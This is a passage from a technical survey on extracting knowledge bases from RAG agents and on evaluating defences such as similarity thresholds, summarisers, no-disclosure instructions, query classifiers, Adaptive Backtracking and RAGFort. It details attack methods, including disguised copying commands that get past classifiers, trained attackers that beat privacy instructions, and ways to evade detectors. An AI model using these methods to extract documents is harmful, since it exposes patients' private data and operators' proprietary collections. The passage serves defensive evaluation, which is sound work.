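| Neural Bridge RAG | 5 | 100 | 139 | 453 |
| TREC-COVID | 10 | 50 | 69 | 219 |
| SciDocs | 10 | 50 | 69 | 208 |

SNAPRAG needed three to seven times as many queries as random retrieval would. Most of the excess probably came from retrieving the same chunks repeatedly, since perfect copying of every retrieved chunk on Neural Bridge would have reduced the number of queries only from 453 to 412. An attacker who doesn't know the documents can't draw them at random, so no real attack may ever match the random column. Still, the gap is large enough that a better search method could need far fewer queries than SNAPRAG.

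### Why recovery should be plotted against queries

A single recovery rate can't distinguish a defence that slows an attack from one that stops it. Suppose one defence blocks four out of five answers at random, while another makes 60% of the chunks impossible to copy and leaves the rest unprotected. With 1,000 chunks, five per query and random retrieval, the expected recovery rates would be:

| Queries | No defence | Blocks 80% of answers | Protects 60% of chunks |
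|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 10% | 16% |
| 500 | 92% | 39% | 37% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 86% | 40% |

After 100 queries, blocking answers looks better than the other defence. After 500, the two look about the same. After 2,000, blocking has let most of the collection leak, while the other defence will never leak more than 40%. A curve of recovery against queries would show recovery still rising under blocking and levelling off under the other defence.

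Jiang and colleagues and Coşğun and colleagues publish such curves for their attacks. Xie and colleagues give only the rate at the end of each attack. For example, Pirates extracted 50.2% of agent A's chunks despite RAGFort, but readers can't tell whether the attack had stalled or would have extracted more with further attempts.

A curve can flatten because the attack program has run out of new queries, rather than because the defence has reached its limit. RAG-Thief stopped early on several agents that still had many chunks left to steal. On the biomedical agent of Di Maio and colleagues, it stopped after 293 attacks, having recovered 15.7% of the chunks. Pirates had recovered 27.1% by the same point and eventually reached 88.8%.

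The budget in a test should also match what a real attacker can afford. Coşğun and colleagues measured the text their attacks sent and received and priced it at October 2026 rates. Copying half of a 1,000-chunk collection with SNAPRAG would cost between $0.33 and $0.60 at the rates for GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, and between $33 and $60 at the rates for GPT-6 Astra. A budget of 1,500 attempts is therefore reasonable for an attacker who wants a commercially valuable collection.

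An attack that uses fewer queries isn't always cheaper or faster. On Mini-Wikipedia, SNAPRAG used 953 queries in the cost test and Pirates used 1,610, but at one set of prices SNAPRAG cost slightly more ($11.56 against $10.98) because it received more text. SNAPRAG also takes a long time to prepare its queries. The recorded times imply that it took 22 to 27 hours to copy half of each collection, while RAG-Thief took only about six hours for the Covid-19 papers. SNAPRAG is the greater threat to a service that limits the number of queries, but RAG-Thief may be the better choice for an attacker with little time.

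Limiting the number of queries per day mainly slows an attacker down. Di Maio and colleagues make this point in general terms. Based on SNAPRAG's results, an attacker limited to 100 queries a day would need three days to copy half of the SciDocs collection and ten days to copy half of Mini-Wikipedia.

### What SNAPRAG means for earlier defence tests

SNAPRAG copied more from each of the five undefended agents than RAG-Thief or Pirates did, beating the better of the two by 7.7 to 19.9 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of up to 6.77 times fewer queries comes from a comparison with the weaker rival on one agent. SNAPRAG's advantage over the stronger rival was smaller but held on every agent, with that rival needing 1.18 to 1.98 times as many queries to copy half the collection.

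Xie and colleagues also ran only two attacks, RAG-Thief and Pirates. One of their agents has the same generator, embedding model and document source as the Mini-BioASQ agent in the SNAPRAG tests. On the Mini-BioASQ agent, SNAPRAG copied 69.7% of the chunks in 2,000 queries and Pirates copied 61.0%. The published recovery rates for RAGFort, summarisation and CanaryRAG therefore no longer show how much the strongest known attack can recover. A new test of any of these defences should include SNAPRAG, and preferably ALDEN too, since Coşğun and colleagues did not compare SNAPRAG with ALDEN. The only defence they tried against SNAPRAG was a general moderation model.

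SNAPRAG's lead should not be added to the earlier rates, because a better search method doesn't help equally against every defence, and only testing can show how much it helps against each. It could help a lot against a defence that keeps the attacker within a few topics, but it would probably help less against CanaryRAG, which reacts to the copying itself. SNAPRAG asks the generator to copy its retrieved text just as the older attacks do, so it should set off CanaryRAG's alarm about as often.

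Some evidence suggests that a defence that works against one attack may not work against a newer one. Summarisation reduced RAG-Thief's recovery rate on agent B from 49.6% to 10.4%, but Lyu and colleagues report that it did little to reduce the number of chunks that the newer attack, ALDEN, obtained. The agents and counting rules differed, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but they are a good reason not to rely on the 10.4% figure.

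### Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

In an adaptive evaluation, the researcher uses full knowledge of how the defence works to design an attack meant to get around it. Research on extraction also uses "adaptive" in a weaker sense, for any attack that uses earlier answers to write its next queries. RAG-Thief, Pirates and SNAPRAG are adaptive in this sense, but none of them changes its methods to suit a particular defence. A defence can therefore perform well against them without having been tested against an attack designed to defeat it.

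A defence tested only against older attacks may look better than it is, because its designers could adjust it until those attacks failed, while the attackers had no chance to respond. The defence may also depend on a detail that an attacker could easily change, such as the wording of a command or the layout of the stolen text.

Tests of filters that look for copied text show how much adapting the attack can matter. Wang, Qu and colleagues tried an overlap filter against an unchanged version of Pirates, and it stopped most of the attack's queries from getting a usable answer. Jiang and colleagues tested a filter that searches answers for text from the knowledge base, but they first changed RAG-Thief so that the stolen text would come back in a different layout. The recovery rate fell only from 81% to 80% with one generator and from 80% to 79% with another. The two filters were not identical,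 and the overlap filter might have caught the altered layout. But the second filter could easily have looked effective if it had been tested against an unchanged attack.

Xie and colleagues designed attacks specifically to evade CanaryRAG, but they ran these attacks only on agent A and reported how often CanaryRAG detected them, not how many chunks the attacks recovered. A detection rate can't be converted into a recovery rate, because one missed query might expose five new chunks or none. They also conclude from their main recovery test that CanaryRAG works "even against canary-aware adversaries", but the attackers they describe in that test knew only the agent's subject. The low recovery rates of 0.2% to 8.8% therefore apply to attackers who didn't know about CanaryRAG.

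## Filtering, summarising and instructing the model

An operator can add the simplest defences to an existing agent without changing its documents or retraining its generator. Similarity thresholds and rerankers filter the retrieved chunks, summarisers shorten them, and an added instruction specifies what the generator should keep private. A classifier can reject suspicious queries before retrieval, and a cap can limit the answer's length.

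Qi and colleagues compared four such defences in their 2026 KDD benchmark: a threshold, a summary instruction, an instruction not to disclose private text, and a query classifier. They ran six attacks against each defence on four datasets, which contained medical dialogues, company emails, *Harry Potter* text and Pokémon entries. Five of the attacks use the same command to copy the retrieved text and differ only in how they steer retrieval. The sixth, IKEA, uses ordinary questions with no command. None of the defences gave complete protection. The main comparison uses five measures of the attacker's success and none of how much each defence harms ordinary answers.

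### Similarity thresholds

Top-*k* retrieval returns *k* chunks even when nothing in the collection is relevant. A threshold removes any chunk whose similarity to the query is below a set minimum. For the clinic's ibuprofen question, the painkiller exchange scored 0.95, the salt exchange 0.42 and the ear infection exchange 0.14. A minimum of 0.3 would exclude the ear infection exchange, and a minimum of 0.5 would also exclude the salt exchange.

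This hinders attacks whose queries are largely unrelated to the documents. The table gives retrieval effectiveness, which is the number of different chunks retrieved divided by the total number of retrievals, averaged over the four datasets.

| Attack | How it steers retrieval | No threshold | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | Has a language model write a random sentence | 11.7% | 6.0% |
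| Random tokens | Joins random tokens together | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| Random embeddings | Builds a query with an embedding like that of a random Wikipedia sentence | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| DGEA | Builds a query far from the chunks already stolen | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| RAG-Thief | Continues stolen text | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| IKEA | Asks about topics in the collection's field | 24.5% | 31.3% |

The threshold more than halved DGEA's score but barely affected RAG-Thief's. IKEA's score rose, most likely because the filter shrank the denominator. Attackers can also regain some of the lost score. When Qi and colleagues made each query differ from the attacker's earlier ones, DGEA's score under the threshold rose from 24.0% to 30.4%.

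Qi and colleagues then varied the minimum similarity from −1, which removes nothing, to 0.7. Results did not change at settings up to 0. At 0.3, the three random attacks and DGEA lost much of their effectiveness, while RAG-Thief and IKEA kept most of theirs. At 0.5 and 0.7, retrieval effectiveness fell close to zero for nearly every attack. But recall, the share of relevant chunks that the system finds, also fell sharply between 0.3 and 0.7. No tested setting stopped IKEA while leaving ordinary retrieval intact.

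The similarity scores explain this result. On the medical dialogues, queries from DGEA and the random-embedding attack mostly scored about 0.2 against the chunks they retrieved, while those from RAG-Thief and IKEA centred on 0.4. A question about treating migraine has an embedding close to stored exchanges about migraine, whether a patient or an attacker wrote it. The filter measures only relevance to the documents, so it treats on-topic attack queries the same as ordinary users' questions.

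Zeng and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2024. They set a maximum distance between embeddings, so a smaller maximum makes the filter stricter. They tested medical dialogues with random web text and with requests for advice about named diseases. They measured answer quality by ROUGE-L against the doctors' answers.

| Maximum distance | Random text: outputs close to stored dialogues | Named diseases: cases extracted | Answer quality |
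|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 129 | 122 | 0.391 |
| 0.8 | 68 | 127 | 0.361 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 112 | 0.370 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 73 | 0.358 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.274 |

At a distance of 0.6, the filter almost eliminated the random attack and lowered quality by 5%, but the attacker who named diseases still extracted 92% as many cases as before. Only the strictest setting stopped that attacker, and it lowered the quality score by 30%. The test questions came from the same dataset as the stored dialogues and probably resembled them more than real patients' questions would, so the filter could reduce quality more for a clinic's patients.

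An operator can't copy a threshold from another system, because embedding models put their scores on different scales. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on systems that discarded chunks scoring below 0.75, a higher threshold than any in the KDD sweep. One of them, *Pirates of the RAG*, still extracted 88.3% of the maximum number of chunks that its 200 queries could have retrieved from a collection of emails. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), which studies a different attack on retrieval systems, also found that a threshold's effect depends on the embedding model. A threshold of 0.25 had almost no effect on that attack. An operator would need to measure how chunks score against real users' questions, then choose the highest threshold that keeps the chunks those users need.

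### Reranking

A reranker is a second model that compares each retrieved chunk with the query more carefully and puts the most relevant chunks first. It can improve ordinary answers by giving the generator better material or a better order. As a defence, it is meant to make the generator rely more on relevant text and repeat less of the rest.

Reranking that only reorders chunks leaves the same ones in the prompt, and a command to repeat everything applies to all of them. In Zeng and colleagues' random-text attack on medical dialogues, the system retrieved 331 different records with or without reranking. Reranking changed the number of outputs close to stored text from 114 to 115. On emails, the number of such outputs fell from 112 to 93, but in the attack that named diseases, the number of extracted cases rose from 89 to 98. Zhang and colleagues also found only small changes, none statistically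 significant.

Some systems retrieve a larger pool first and let the reranker choose the best *k*. This changes which chunks the generator receives but not how many, so the attacker still has *k* chunks to copy. Reranking could help more if it removed chunks, for example those with sensitive contents, as Lyu and colleagues suggest. It would then act as a filter and could remove text that an honest user needs.

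Other additions meant to improve answers can make extraction easier. Zhang and colleagues added a query rewriter, a language model that turns one query into several versions to widen the search. It raised the attackers' average coverage and helped weak attack queries the most.

### Summarising the retrieved text

A summariser can reduce copying by shortening the text before the generator receives it. Zeng and colleagues gave a separate model the user's query and each retrieved document, and asked it to keep only the text relevant to the query. One version had to extract sentences unchanged, while the other could rephrase them. If nothing was relevant, the summariser returned no text.

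Summarising works well against a random query, since little in a patient's record is relevant to a random piece of web text. The number of outputs close to stored medical dialogues fell from 113 to 52 with summaries made of extracted sentences, and to 44 with rephrased summaries. Summarising did almost nothing against an attacker looking for contact details in the emails, who obtained 12 pieces of personal information without summaries, 11 with extracted sentences and 12 with rephrased ones.

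The summariser kept those details because they were relevant to the query. If someone asks the clinic's assistant for a patient's phone number, a good summary of that patient's record consists mainly of the phone number. Rephrasing doesn't help either, because a phone number, diagnosis or dose must stay the same for the summary to be accurate. Lyu and colleagues similarly attribute their attack's success against summaries to the fact that sensitive words often survive the rewording.

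Qi and colleagues used a version that takes less computation, in which an instruction tells the generator itself to summarise the documents and give no more than the query needs. It reduced copying in all six attacks, but the size of the reduction varied widely between collections. The random-token attack's generation effectiveness, measured by ROUGE-L, fell from 100% to 4.2% on Vietnamese medical questions, but only from 60.7% to 36.1% on Chinese medical dialogues. Retrieval effectiveness stayed the same in both cases, so an attacker who found a way around the instruction would have just as much text to copy.

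Summaries can remove a detail that an ordinary user needs, such as an exception to a dosing rule. In Zeng and colleagues' test, summaries lowered the ROUGE-L score of ordinary answers from 0.391 to 0.128, close to the 0.100 that the model scored with no documents. This probably overstates the harm, because an agent that sees the doctors' original replies can raise its score by repeating their stock phrases. But the harm isn't only a matter of wording, because Zhang and colleagues found that summaries also lowered faithfulness, meaning how well the retrieved text supports an answer, as judged by a language model.

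Across their systems, higher faithfulness was correlated with more leakage. This is a serious problem for any defence that makes answers depend less on the documents, because ordinary users also need answers based on those documents.

### Instructions not to disclose

The simplest defence is an instruction in the agent's system prompt not to reveal private or verbatim text. A generator that follows it should refuse requests to repeat its documents. In the KDD benchmark, such an instruction reduced copying and the share of successful queries for most attacks. IKEA was the exception, because its queries don't request anything the instruction forbids.

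How well a strict instruction works depends on the attacker. Yao, Gu and colleagues tested one on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Two attack commands from earlier research revealed 30% and 31% of the private details in the retrieved documents. The researchers then trained another model to write commands that would get past this kind of instruction, rewarding it for each detail that leaked. The trained attacker extracted 69% of the details, and 67% when it attacked a 14-billion-parameter model that it had never practised on.

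They also tried listing the private details in the prompt and telling the generator not to mention them. The trained attacker obtained 91% of them, compared with 93% without protection. The list may even have helped the attacker by giving the generator a second copy of the details to repeat.

Instructions also vary in their effect on ordinary medical questions. In MedPriv-Bench, Guan and colleagues measured the share of answers that revealed at least one private fact, with and without a privacy instruction, and scored usefulness from 0 to 5.

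| Generator | Leaking answers: no instruction | Leaking answers: instruction | Usefulness: no instruction | Usefulness: instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 61.4% | 4.71 | 4.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 4.72 | 4.63 |
| GPT-5-nano | 70.2% | 54.6% | 4.89 | 4.88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.4% | 93.2% | 4.14 | 4.32 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 85.5% | 85.6% | 4.54 | 4.48 |

The instruction reduced usefulness only slightly, but more than half of the answers still leaked even in the best result. It worked much better for facts that point to a particular person, such as a prominent job, than for mental illness. With Claude Haiku 4.5, leakage of identifying facts fell from 36% to 6%, and leakage of mental health facts fell from 88% to 61%. Mental illness is harder to leave out because it often affects which medical advice is right.

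Training can teach the same behaviour more reliably. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter medical model on 885 examples of answers that used private facts without stating them. The share of leaking answers fell from 85.5% to 50.5%, and usefulness rose from 3.87 to 4.25. With the instruction alone, 81.3% of answers leaked. The result varied between training runs, and leakage averaged 57.8% over three runs. Some of the gain in usefulness may come from matching the benchmark's style, since the same process produced the training answers and the answers used for scoring.

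### Query classifiers

A classifier checks only the query, before the system retrieves anything. Qi and colleagues asked a language model to decide whether each query was malicious. This classifier blocked most queries from the five attacks that contained a copying command, but was ineffective against IKEA. A question such as "What are common treatments for migraine?" contains no sign of extraction. The evidence is in the sequence of questions, but the classifier reads each query separately.

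Zhang and colleagues built a less restrictive classifier with GPT-4.1 mini. When it labels a query unsafe, the system removes the copying command and answers the rest. A nurse who asks for the exact text of a protocol might then still get an explanation of it, whereas a system that blocks unsafe queries might return nothing.

The researchers first ran each attack with its usual command on a collection of financial questions. They then replaced the command with one that disguised the copying as a step in a harmless-looking task. The table shows the number of different chunks leaked as a share of the maximum that 200 queries could have retrieved.

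| Attack | Usual command, no defence | Usual command, classifier | Disguised command, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pirates of the RAG* | 48.7% | 0.2% | 57.9% |
| RAG-Thief | 30.3% | 2.0% | 23.1% |
| IKEA with an added command | 13.6% | 0.3% | 52.0% |
| DGEA | 7.5% | 0.8% | 12.6% |

The disguised command got past the classifier, which looks almost perfect against the usual commands. In three of the four attacks, it also extracted more than the usual command had from an undefended system. The classifier had evidently been detecting words such as "repeat" and "verbatim" rather than the purpose of the query.

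The low score for IKEA in the third row is consistent with the KDD result, because Zhang and colleagues added an explicit copying command to IKEA to compare it with the other attacks, and the classifier caught that command. General moderation models can also screen queries, but Coşğun and colleagues found that one did not consistently prevent extraction.

### Answer-length limits

A shorter answer has less room for private details that the user didn't need. When Guan and colleagues added a 100-word limit to the privacy instruction, the share of GPT-5-nano's answers that leaked private details fell from 54.6% to 14.8%, and its usefulness score fell from 4.88 to 4.53 out of 5. Without the limit, its answers averaged 652 words in one sample. Leakage and usefulness were both higher with limits of 300 and 500 words than with 100.

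The real reduction was probably larger. In a sample of 50 GPT-5-nano answers, the automatic detector found leaks in 28%, while human judges found them in 41% on average. For the six other models in the check, all of which wrote shorter answers, the detector reported more leaks than the judges did. The detector therefore probably undercounted leaks before the limit was imposed and may have overcounted them afterwards.

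The language model that wrote these questions knew the private facts but was not allowed to ask for them. In one pattern, it asked which painkillers would be safest after surgery, given the patient's history. Each question stood alone, and none told the agent to copy its documents. These were therefore not extraction attacks. The experiment measures how much private information an agent reveals without being asked for it, so the 14.8% can't be compared with a chunk recovery rate.

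Against a real extraction attack, a length limit would mainly reduce how much text each query can extract. If the clinic's agent retrieves five exchanges of 100 words each, a 100-word answer can copy only one of them in full, so the attacker would need at least five times as many queries to copy the same amount of text. The limit would do less to stop someone who wants a single diagnosis, which takes only a few words. It also has to be a hard cut-off, because an attacker's command might override a limit that exists only as an instruction to the model. However, a hard cut-off can remove the warning at the end of an answer to a patient.

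### Rewriting the answer as the model writes it

Masking private details in a finished answer protects them but can leave gaps in the advice. Removing them from the documents beforehand prevents the generator from using them. Yao, Gu and colleagues designed Adaptive Backtracking to let the generator use the full documents and to intervene only when the generator starts to reveal something private.

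Before the answer begins, a language model lists the private details in the retrieved documents. The system compares each new token of the answer with this list. If a token could begin one of the details, the system generates a few more tokens to check whether it does. In the researchers' example, an attacker asks for career advice and tells the agent to summarise its documents first, one of which describes an AI developer. When the token "AI" appears in the answer, the system checks the next token and confirms the leak.

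If the system deleted only the job title, the answer would probably go on to reveal something else, because it has already introduced a summary of the woman's situation. The system therefore looks for the place where the answer turned towards disclosure. It divides the preceding text into short segments and works backwards, using a language model to label each one as neutral, avoiding disclosure or tending towards disclosure. It then rewrites the answer from the earliest segment labelled as tending towards disclosure. In the example, the new text says that she works in the technology sector, and the generator continues from there.

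The model also receives a hint based on embeddings. GPT-4o wrote many examples of each state, and the average of their embeddings, $c_v$, represents state $v$. For a segment with embedding $x$, the hint gives each state the probability

$$p(v\mid x)=\frac{e^{\cos(x,c_v)}}{\sum_{u=1}^{3}e^{\cos(x,c_u)}}$$

This is a weak hint, because cosine similarities lie in a narrow range. For example, similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 would give probabilities of 38%, 31% and 31%. Even so, removing the hint lowered the method's combined privacy and quality score from 0.86 to 0.82. Asking the model directly where to go back to, without the states or the hint, lowered the score to 0.75.

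The next table compares the method with the alternatives against the trained attacker on the 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o mini graded the answers to 500 ordinary questions, apparently out of 10.

| Defence | Private details revealed | Queries revealing at least one | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 97.1% | 8.64 |
| Instruction not to disclose | 68.6% | 74.1% | 8.52 |
| Masking the finished answer | 10.0% | 33.4% | 8.03 |
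| Removing details from the documents | 10.1% | 34.3% | 8.16 |
| Adaptive Backtracking | 5.8% | 21.3% | 8.34 |
| No retrieval | 0% | 0% | 7.17 |

Retrieval raised answer quality from 7.17 to 8.64. Adaptive Backtracking kept 80% of this gain, compared with 67% for removing details from the documents and 59% for masking. Of the defences that used retrieval, it leaked the least on both measures in the table, though about one hostile query in five still revealed something. But it revealed every private detail in at least one document for 4.3% of queries, compared with 2.1% for removing the details beforehand. On the 14-billion-parameter model, this gap was wider (8.6% against 2.1%), and masking revealed a slightly smaller share of the private details than Adaptive Backtracking did (6.6% against 6.9%).

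The attacker in this test had trained against an instruction not to disclose, not against Adaptive Backtracking. An attacker who knew about the list could ask for each detail to be reworded, translated or written with its letters separated, and exact matching would miss it. Yao, Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the method has difficulty with disguised leaks.

The method also protects only personal details. If the clinic's assistant copied a 200-word exchange and replaced the patient's name and job with vaguer words, the copy would still easily count as a recovered chunk. The patient would be safer, but a rival could still build an assistant from the clinic's medical advice.

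## RAGFort: separating topics and constraining generation

RAGFort changes both the index that the retriever searches and how the generator selects words. Li and colleagues designed it around two ways an extraction attack expands, both of which RAG-Thief uses. In within-topic extraction, the attacker gets more detail about a subject already found, such as further exchanges about blood pressure. In cross-topic extraction, the attacker uses stolen text to reach new subjects, for example by using a mention of kidney damage in the blood pressure exchanges to find exchanges about dialysis.

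Li and colleagues argue that earlier defences each block only one of these paths. Summarising hides detail within a topic, while a similarity threshold keeps loosely related chunks out of the prompt. They also think the two are hard to combine, because a strict threshold leaves only a few chunks and a summary works best when it can blend several. That conflict seems avoidable, because the summariser that Zeng and colleagues tested handled one document at a time. An operator could run it on the chunks that pass the threshold.

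### The masking experiment

To test whether a defence needs to block both paths, Li and colleagues simulated an attacker who had stolen everything except a protected part of the collection. They removed up to 60% of a knowledge base, taking out detailed entries within each topic, whole topics such as dermatology or algebra, or both. They then built a RAG system on the rest and measured how many questions it answered correctly.

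RAGFort appears to swap the descriptions of its two single-path conditions. Under "Inter-class Protection", its name for blocking cross-topic extraction, the paper describes removing entries within each category and says that this simulates intra-class protection. Under "Intra-class Protection", it describes removing whole categories. Readers therefore can't be sure which curve in the results belongs to which condition, though the mix-up doesn't affect the curve for joint protection.

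Joint protection lowered accuracy more than either condition alone on all three collections, and the gap widened as the protected share grew. Li and colleagues conclude that the two protections complement each other, but they don't explain how they calculated the protected share in the joint condition, which weakens the evidence. If "40%" meant removing 40% of the topics and then 40% of the entries in the remaining topics, 64% of the collection would be gone, and accuracy would fall further simply because more text was missing.

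The experiment also involved no attack, so it can't show that any defence achieves such protection. On the medical data, accuracy stayed at roughly 58% or higher even with 60% of the knowledge protected. The generator probably answered many questions from its training or from similar records, so a rival's assistant could still be useful with much of the collection missing.

### Moving the topics apart

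The retrieval part of RAGFort is meant to stop a query about one topic from also fetching chunks about neighbouring topics. The operator prepares it before deploying the agent.

An ordinary embedding model, such as Sentence-BERT, turns every chunk into an embedding. A clustering program called HDBSCAN (hierarchical density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise) then finds regions where the embeddings lie close together and treats each region as a topic. The operator doesn't have to choose the number of topics. HDBSCAN can leave an isolated chunk outside every cluster, and an exchange about a rare disease could easily be such a chunk. Li and colleagues give every chunk a topic label but don't explain what happens to these outliers.

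Next, the operator trains a new embedding model with a loss function from Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, who developed it for classifying images. Training adjusts the model to make this number as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{-1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{\cos(v_i,v_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}e^{\cos(v_i,v_a)/\tau}}$$

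- $B$ is the number of chunks in one training batch, and $v_i$ is the new embedding of chunk $i$.
- $P(i)$ is the set of other chunks in the batch from the same cluster as chunk $i$, and $|P(i)|$ is their number.
- $A(i)$ is the set of all other chunks in the batch, from any cluster.
- $\tau$, the temperature, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the result.

The fraction is close to 1 when chunk $i$ is much more similar to a chunk from its own cluster than to the rest of the batch. Its logarithm is then close to 0, so the pair adds little to the loss.

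Suppose the painkiller exchange is in a batch with one exchange from its own cluster (similarity 0.6), one about kidney disease (0.5) and one about an ear infection (0.1). With a temperature of 0.1, the fraction is 0.73 and the painkiller exchange adds 0.32 to the loss. If training pulls it closer to the exchange from its own cluster (0.9) and pushes it away from the one about kidney disease (0.2), while the ear infection stays at 0.1, the fraction rises above 0.99 and the painkiller exchange adds only about 0.001.

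The ear infection hardly matters in this example because a low temperature gives most of the weight to the closest chunks. Khosla and colleagues show that the loss makes the largest corrections for such difficult cases. This suits RAGFort, since an attacker is most likely to cross between topics where they lie close together. But Khosla and colleagues trained on images with known labels, while RAGFort uses labels estimated by HDBSCAN, a clustering program. If HDBSCAN splits one subject into two, training will push the halves apart.

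Finally, the new model re-embeds every chunk, and these embeddings replace the old index. The generator still receives the original text. Li and colleagues leave the query encoder, which embeds users' questions, unchanged.

Keeping the old query encoder could harm ordinary retrieval. The loss depends only on how similar the chunks are to one another. If training rotated all the chunk embeddings together, the loss would stay the same, but every chunk's similarity to a patient's question would change. Li and colleagues don't report retrieval recall, but their accuracy results suggest the damage was small. With RAGFort, accuracy on a collection of company emails stayed at about 99%, but it fell noticeably when they removed emails in the masking experiment.

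Even with topics moved apart, an attacker can still reach the cluster on kidney disease by asking about it directly, much as IKEA would. The separation could also hurt a patient whose question spans two topics, such as asthma treatment during pregnancy, if all the retrieved chunks come from one cluster. The accuracy tests would rarely reveal this problem, because one stored record is probably enough to answer most of their questions.

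### Choosing between two models at each token

The generation part of RAGFort is meant to reduce copying within a topic. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and a larger reference model checks them. For each token, a rule determines whether to follow the draft model's probabilities or the reference model's.

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding*, developed this method to make language models faster. Their rule switches to the reference model when it is sufficiently more confident than the draft model. Li and colleagues added a term about copying. RAGFort switches to the reference model if

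$$\max_y q_t(y)<\max_y p_t(y)-\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p_t,q_t)+\eta\,\frac{q_t(c)}{p_t(c)}$$

Here $t$ is the position in the answer, and $q_t(y)$ and $p_t(y)$ are the probabilities that the draft and reference models assign to a possible next token $y$. Each maximum is therefore the probability of that model's most likely token. The two models generate a retrieved chunk $c$ with probabilities $q_t(c)$ and $p_t(c)$. The operator chooses the weights $\alpha$ and $\eta$.

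$D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, which measures how much the models disagree:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p_t,q_t)=\sum_y\max\{0,\;p_t(y)-q_t(y)\}$$

The disagreement between the draft and reference models is 0 if their probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no possible token in common. Greater disagreement makes a switch less likely, because the system would have to discard more of the draft model's work. The copying term makes a switch more likely when the draft model is more likely than the reference model to reproduce the chunk.

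Suppose the clinic's chunk contains "Do not take ibuprofen with lisinopril", and the answer has reached "Do not take ibuprofen with". The models give these invented probabilities for the next token:

| Next token | Draft model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| lisinopril | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| blood (as in "blood pressure tablets") | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| your | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The distance is 0.30, since only "blood" is more likely under the reference model. With $\alpha=0.2$ and no copying term, the right side of the rule is 0.50 − 0.06, or 0.44. The draft model's maximum, 0.70, is larger, so the system keeps the draft. For the copying term, we use the probability of "lisinopril" as a stand-in for the probability of the whole chunk, which gives a ratio of 0.70/0.40, or 1.75. With $\eta=0.2$, the term adds 0.35 and raises the right side to 0.79. This is larger than 0.70, so the system switches.

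After a switch, the system still accepts the draft model's "lisinopril" with a probability of 0.40/0.70, or 57%, and otherwise writes "blood". This lowers the overall chance of "lisinopril" from 70% to 40%, the probability the reference model assigns it.

This procedure does not make the reference model safe. The reference model is an ordinary language model that reads the same private chunks, and larger models tend to copy more faithfully on request. The rule can only choose the model that is less likely to copy at a given moment. If an attacker's command makes both models almost certain to repeat the chunk, the attacker will get it whichever model the rule chooses.

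Li and colleagues don't explain how they calculate a whole chunk's probability at a single token, which the formula requires. If they multiply the probabilities of the chunk's tokens, the ratio can become enormous. For a 200-token chunk, a draft model that gives every token a 10% higher probability than the reference model would produce a ratio of about 190 million. The formula also includes only one chunk, although their systems retrieve five.

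Narasimhan and colleagues point out another weakness of comparing the models' most probable tokens. The draft model may propose a token other than its most probable one, so the system can accept a poor token merely because the draft model gave a different one a high probability. They got better results in most tests with rules that examine the proposed token itself.

### What the regret bound covers

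Li and colleagues prove that their practical rule is close to the best possible switching rule. The best rule would need the true probabilities of the next token, $\mathbb{P}_t$, which nobody knows, so the practical rule uses the models' confidence instead. If $L(\hat r)$ is the loss of the practical rule and $\min_r L(r)$ is the loss of the best one, the difference, called the regret, satisfies

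$$L(\hat r)-\min_r L(r)\le\max_y|\mathbb{P}_t(y)-q_t(y)|+\max_y|\mathbb{P}_t(y)-p_t(y)|$$

The loss $L$ combines the chance of predicting the wrong token with the penalties for switching and copying. The bound is small if both models predict text accurately. In the ibuprofen example, if the true probabilities were 0.30 for "lisinopril", 0.60 for "blood" and 0.10 for "your", the bound would be 0.40 + 0.10, or 0.50.

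This bound compares one switching rule with another, so it doesn't guarantee privacy. Even the best switching rule has to choose between two models that may both copy. The bound applies to one token after a fixed stretch of text, so it doesn't limit how much an attacker collects over a whole answer or 1,000 queries. Its right side is also the same as in the bound that Narasimhan and colleagues proved for their rule, which has no copying term. An accurate model can still leak documents, because after a command to repeat a document, the most accurate continuation may be the document itself.

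### What the tests found

Li and colleagues tested RAGFort on 2,500 medical dialogues from HealthCareMagic, 2,000 emails from the company Enron and 320 mathematics problems from MathQA. They used three generators:

- Qwen-14B, with Qwen-7B as the draft model
- Gemma-3-27B, with Gemma-3-4B as the draft model
- DeepSeek-R1-8B, which served as both draft and reference model at different temperatures (settings for how randomly a model picks its tokens)

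The RAGFort paper tests the defence against two attacks, RAG-Thief and DGEA (called Worm-Attack in the paper). RAGFort reduced the chunk recovery rate in all 18 combinations of collection, generator and attack. On average, the rate fell to 51% of its undefended level, compared with 75% for topic separation alone and 83% for the two-model cascade alone. The table shows the recovery rates for RAG-Thief against Qwen-14B.

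| Collection | No defence | Topic separation only | Cascade only | Full RAGFort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCareMagic | 57.16% | 41.16% | 51.28% | 27.96% |
| Enron emails | 52.60% | 33.25% | 36.70% | 20.60% |
| MathQA | 70.31% | 54.61% | 65.63% | 38.13% |

The two parts seem to help each other. If they worked independently, the average rate would fall to about 0.75 × 0.83, or 0.62, of its original level, but it fell to 0.51. This is probably because RAG-Thief writes its queries from stolen text, so less copying also gives it less material for finding new topics. This result is better evidence for combining the two defences than the masking experiment, because it comes from real attacks.

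Even so, 27.96% of the medical collection is about 700 dialogues. In Li and colleagues' own averages, recovery was 0.51 of the undefended rate with RAGFort, 0.91 with reranking and 0.87 with summarising. RAGFort's rate is therefore 44% lower than reranking's and 41% lower than summarising's, not more than half lower than earlier defences, as their introduction claims.

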